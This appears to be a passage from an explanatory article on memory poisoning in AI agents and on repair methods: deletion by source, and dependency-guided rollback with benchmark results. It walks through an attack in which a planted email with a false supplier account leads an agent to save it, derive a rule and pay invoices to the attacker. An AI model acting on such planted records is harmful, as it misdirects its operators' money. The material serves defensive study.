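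The researchers used 25 tasks to test whether deleting the records stopped the attack. The attack triggered in 17 tasks when the planted record was in the model's context and in 10 when the system used the skill library. After the researchers deleted the source records, it still triggered in 8. The paper's headline figure, that 80% of skill-based attacks survive deletion, is the ratio of 8 to 10. The skills were stored separately from the records, so the drop from 10 to 8 may be due to chance in which skills the model selected.

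These tests used one language model, and no harmful action took place. An attack counted as triggered if the system chose a skill that the detectors judged to break the rules. But whatever the exact rate, deleting a record can't remove a skill stored elsewhere. Ying and colleagues recommend linking each skill to its source records, so that deleting a record prompts a review of every skill made from it.

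### Deleting by source

A recorded source also helps with cleaning up ordinary entries, because it lets an operator delete everything that came from an untrusted source. *memorywire* reports that on PurgeBench, its companion benchmark, the field recording each entry's source helped most in recovering a poisoned memory. The same developer wrote both the benchmark and the tool that records the sources, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

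Deleting by source also removes honest entries from the same sources, so it suits an emergency better than routine maintenance. It can also miss entries with no recorded source, since *memorywire* makes that field optional. Some memory systems make even a single deletion difficult. Cognee, for example, doesn't expose the identifiers of its stored entries, so outside software can't specify which one to delete.

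### Rollback that follows dependencies

A more selective repair removes only what depended on the false record. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to do this. They point out that an attacker needs only one successful route, whereas a repair has to deal with every place where the false record could take effect again.

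Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed a method that works from a log of what the AI agent used at each step. Imagine that an email falsely gives a new account for a supplier called Harlow, ending in 4471, and the AI agent saves a note of it. From the note, it writes a summary saying that Harlow has moved its account to 4471. From the note and the summary, it derives a rule to pay Harlow's invoices to that account without asking. It then follows the rule and pays an invoice. When Harlow complains that no money has arrived, the operator finds the false note. The repair has five steps:

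1. The software uses the log to draw a graph, with an arrow from each item to anything that used it. The note leads to the summary, the note and summary lead to the rule, and the rule leads to the payment plan, the payment and the AI agent's final answer.
2. Starting from the note, it follows the arrows and marks everything it reaches. A hotel booking made later the same day stays unmarked, because it used none of these items.
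3. It checks whether each marked item has support from an unmarked source. Here the summary and the rule have none.
4. It deletes the note. It quarantines the summary and the rule because they contain 4471, a detail found in no clean memory. It also stops later steps from using the old plan and answer as evidence.
5. The AI agent repeats only the steps it needs for a correct answer. It searches the repaired memory, finds Harlow's old account, makes a new plan and answers again.

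The third step is lenient. If the summary had also used a delivery record to say that Harlow ships on Tuesdays, that one clean source would keep the whole summary in the file, including the false account number. The rule would stay too, because it draws on the summary. In the researchers' main test, 141 of 143 derived memories passed this check, and the software quarantined none. The repairs consisted mostly of deleting the false memories and repeating the steps that had produced them.

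Repeating those steps could also bring the false note back. In the tests, the researchers corrupted memories that the AI agent had made from sound material, so repeating the step could produce a correct memory. In the Harlow example, the material is the attacker's email, so the agent might save the false account again unless the operator removed the email first.

### Repairs that last

The main test had 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, all run with GPT-4o. The researchers checked whether the repaired AI agent gave the right answer, then loaded its memory into a fresh session to see whether the error came back. The table's third column of figures is calculated from the first two.

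| Repair method | Correct answer | Error returned | Correct both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the AI agent had retrieved | 34% | 43% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77% | 12% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85% | 27% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Same, but repeat nearly every step | 84% | 7% | 78% | 24.0 |

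Rollback gave the most correct answers and kept every good memory. However, its errors returned more often, so a language model planning the repair did slightly better over both sessions. Most of the returning errors involved outdated records that the AI agent should have deleted or updated. Repeating nearly every step gave the most lasting repairs but took about four times as many model calls. An operator might accept the extra calls for a memory that controls payments.

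In a second test of 50 cases, most with several false memories, rollback got 68% right and the language model planner got 26%. Errors seldom returned with either method, so rollback was clearly better in this test.

### What to log and what rollback cannot undo

Wang and colleagues do not try to reconstruct missing links from ordinary text logs, so the software has to record them as the AI agent works. For each memory, it needs to log:

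- an identifier, the source and the time of writing
- the step that wrote the memory or last changed it
- the older memories it came from or replaced
- whether it is active, deleted, quarantined or replaced.

For each step the AI agent takes, the log also needs to record the memories and earlier steps the agent used, any tool it called and the details of the call, and the memories it created or cancelled. The repair can leave a false summary in place if the log omits a link, and may discard sound work if the log records a link that didn't exist.

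Somebody also has to identify the false memory before the repair can start. The tests supplied this information, so they didn't measure how well the method works when the identification is wrong or incomplete. The software can't trace a false account number once a clerk has copied it from the AI agent's answer into a spreadsheet.

Rollback repairs only the AI agent's own records. It can't recall an email or reverse a payment, and repeating a payment step without safeguards could send the money twice. But the operator can use the log to list every payment that depended on the false note and take that list to the bank.
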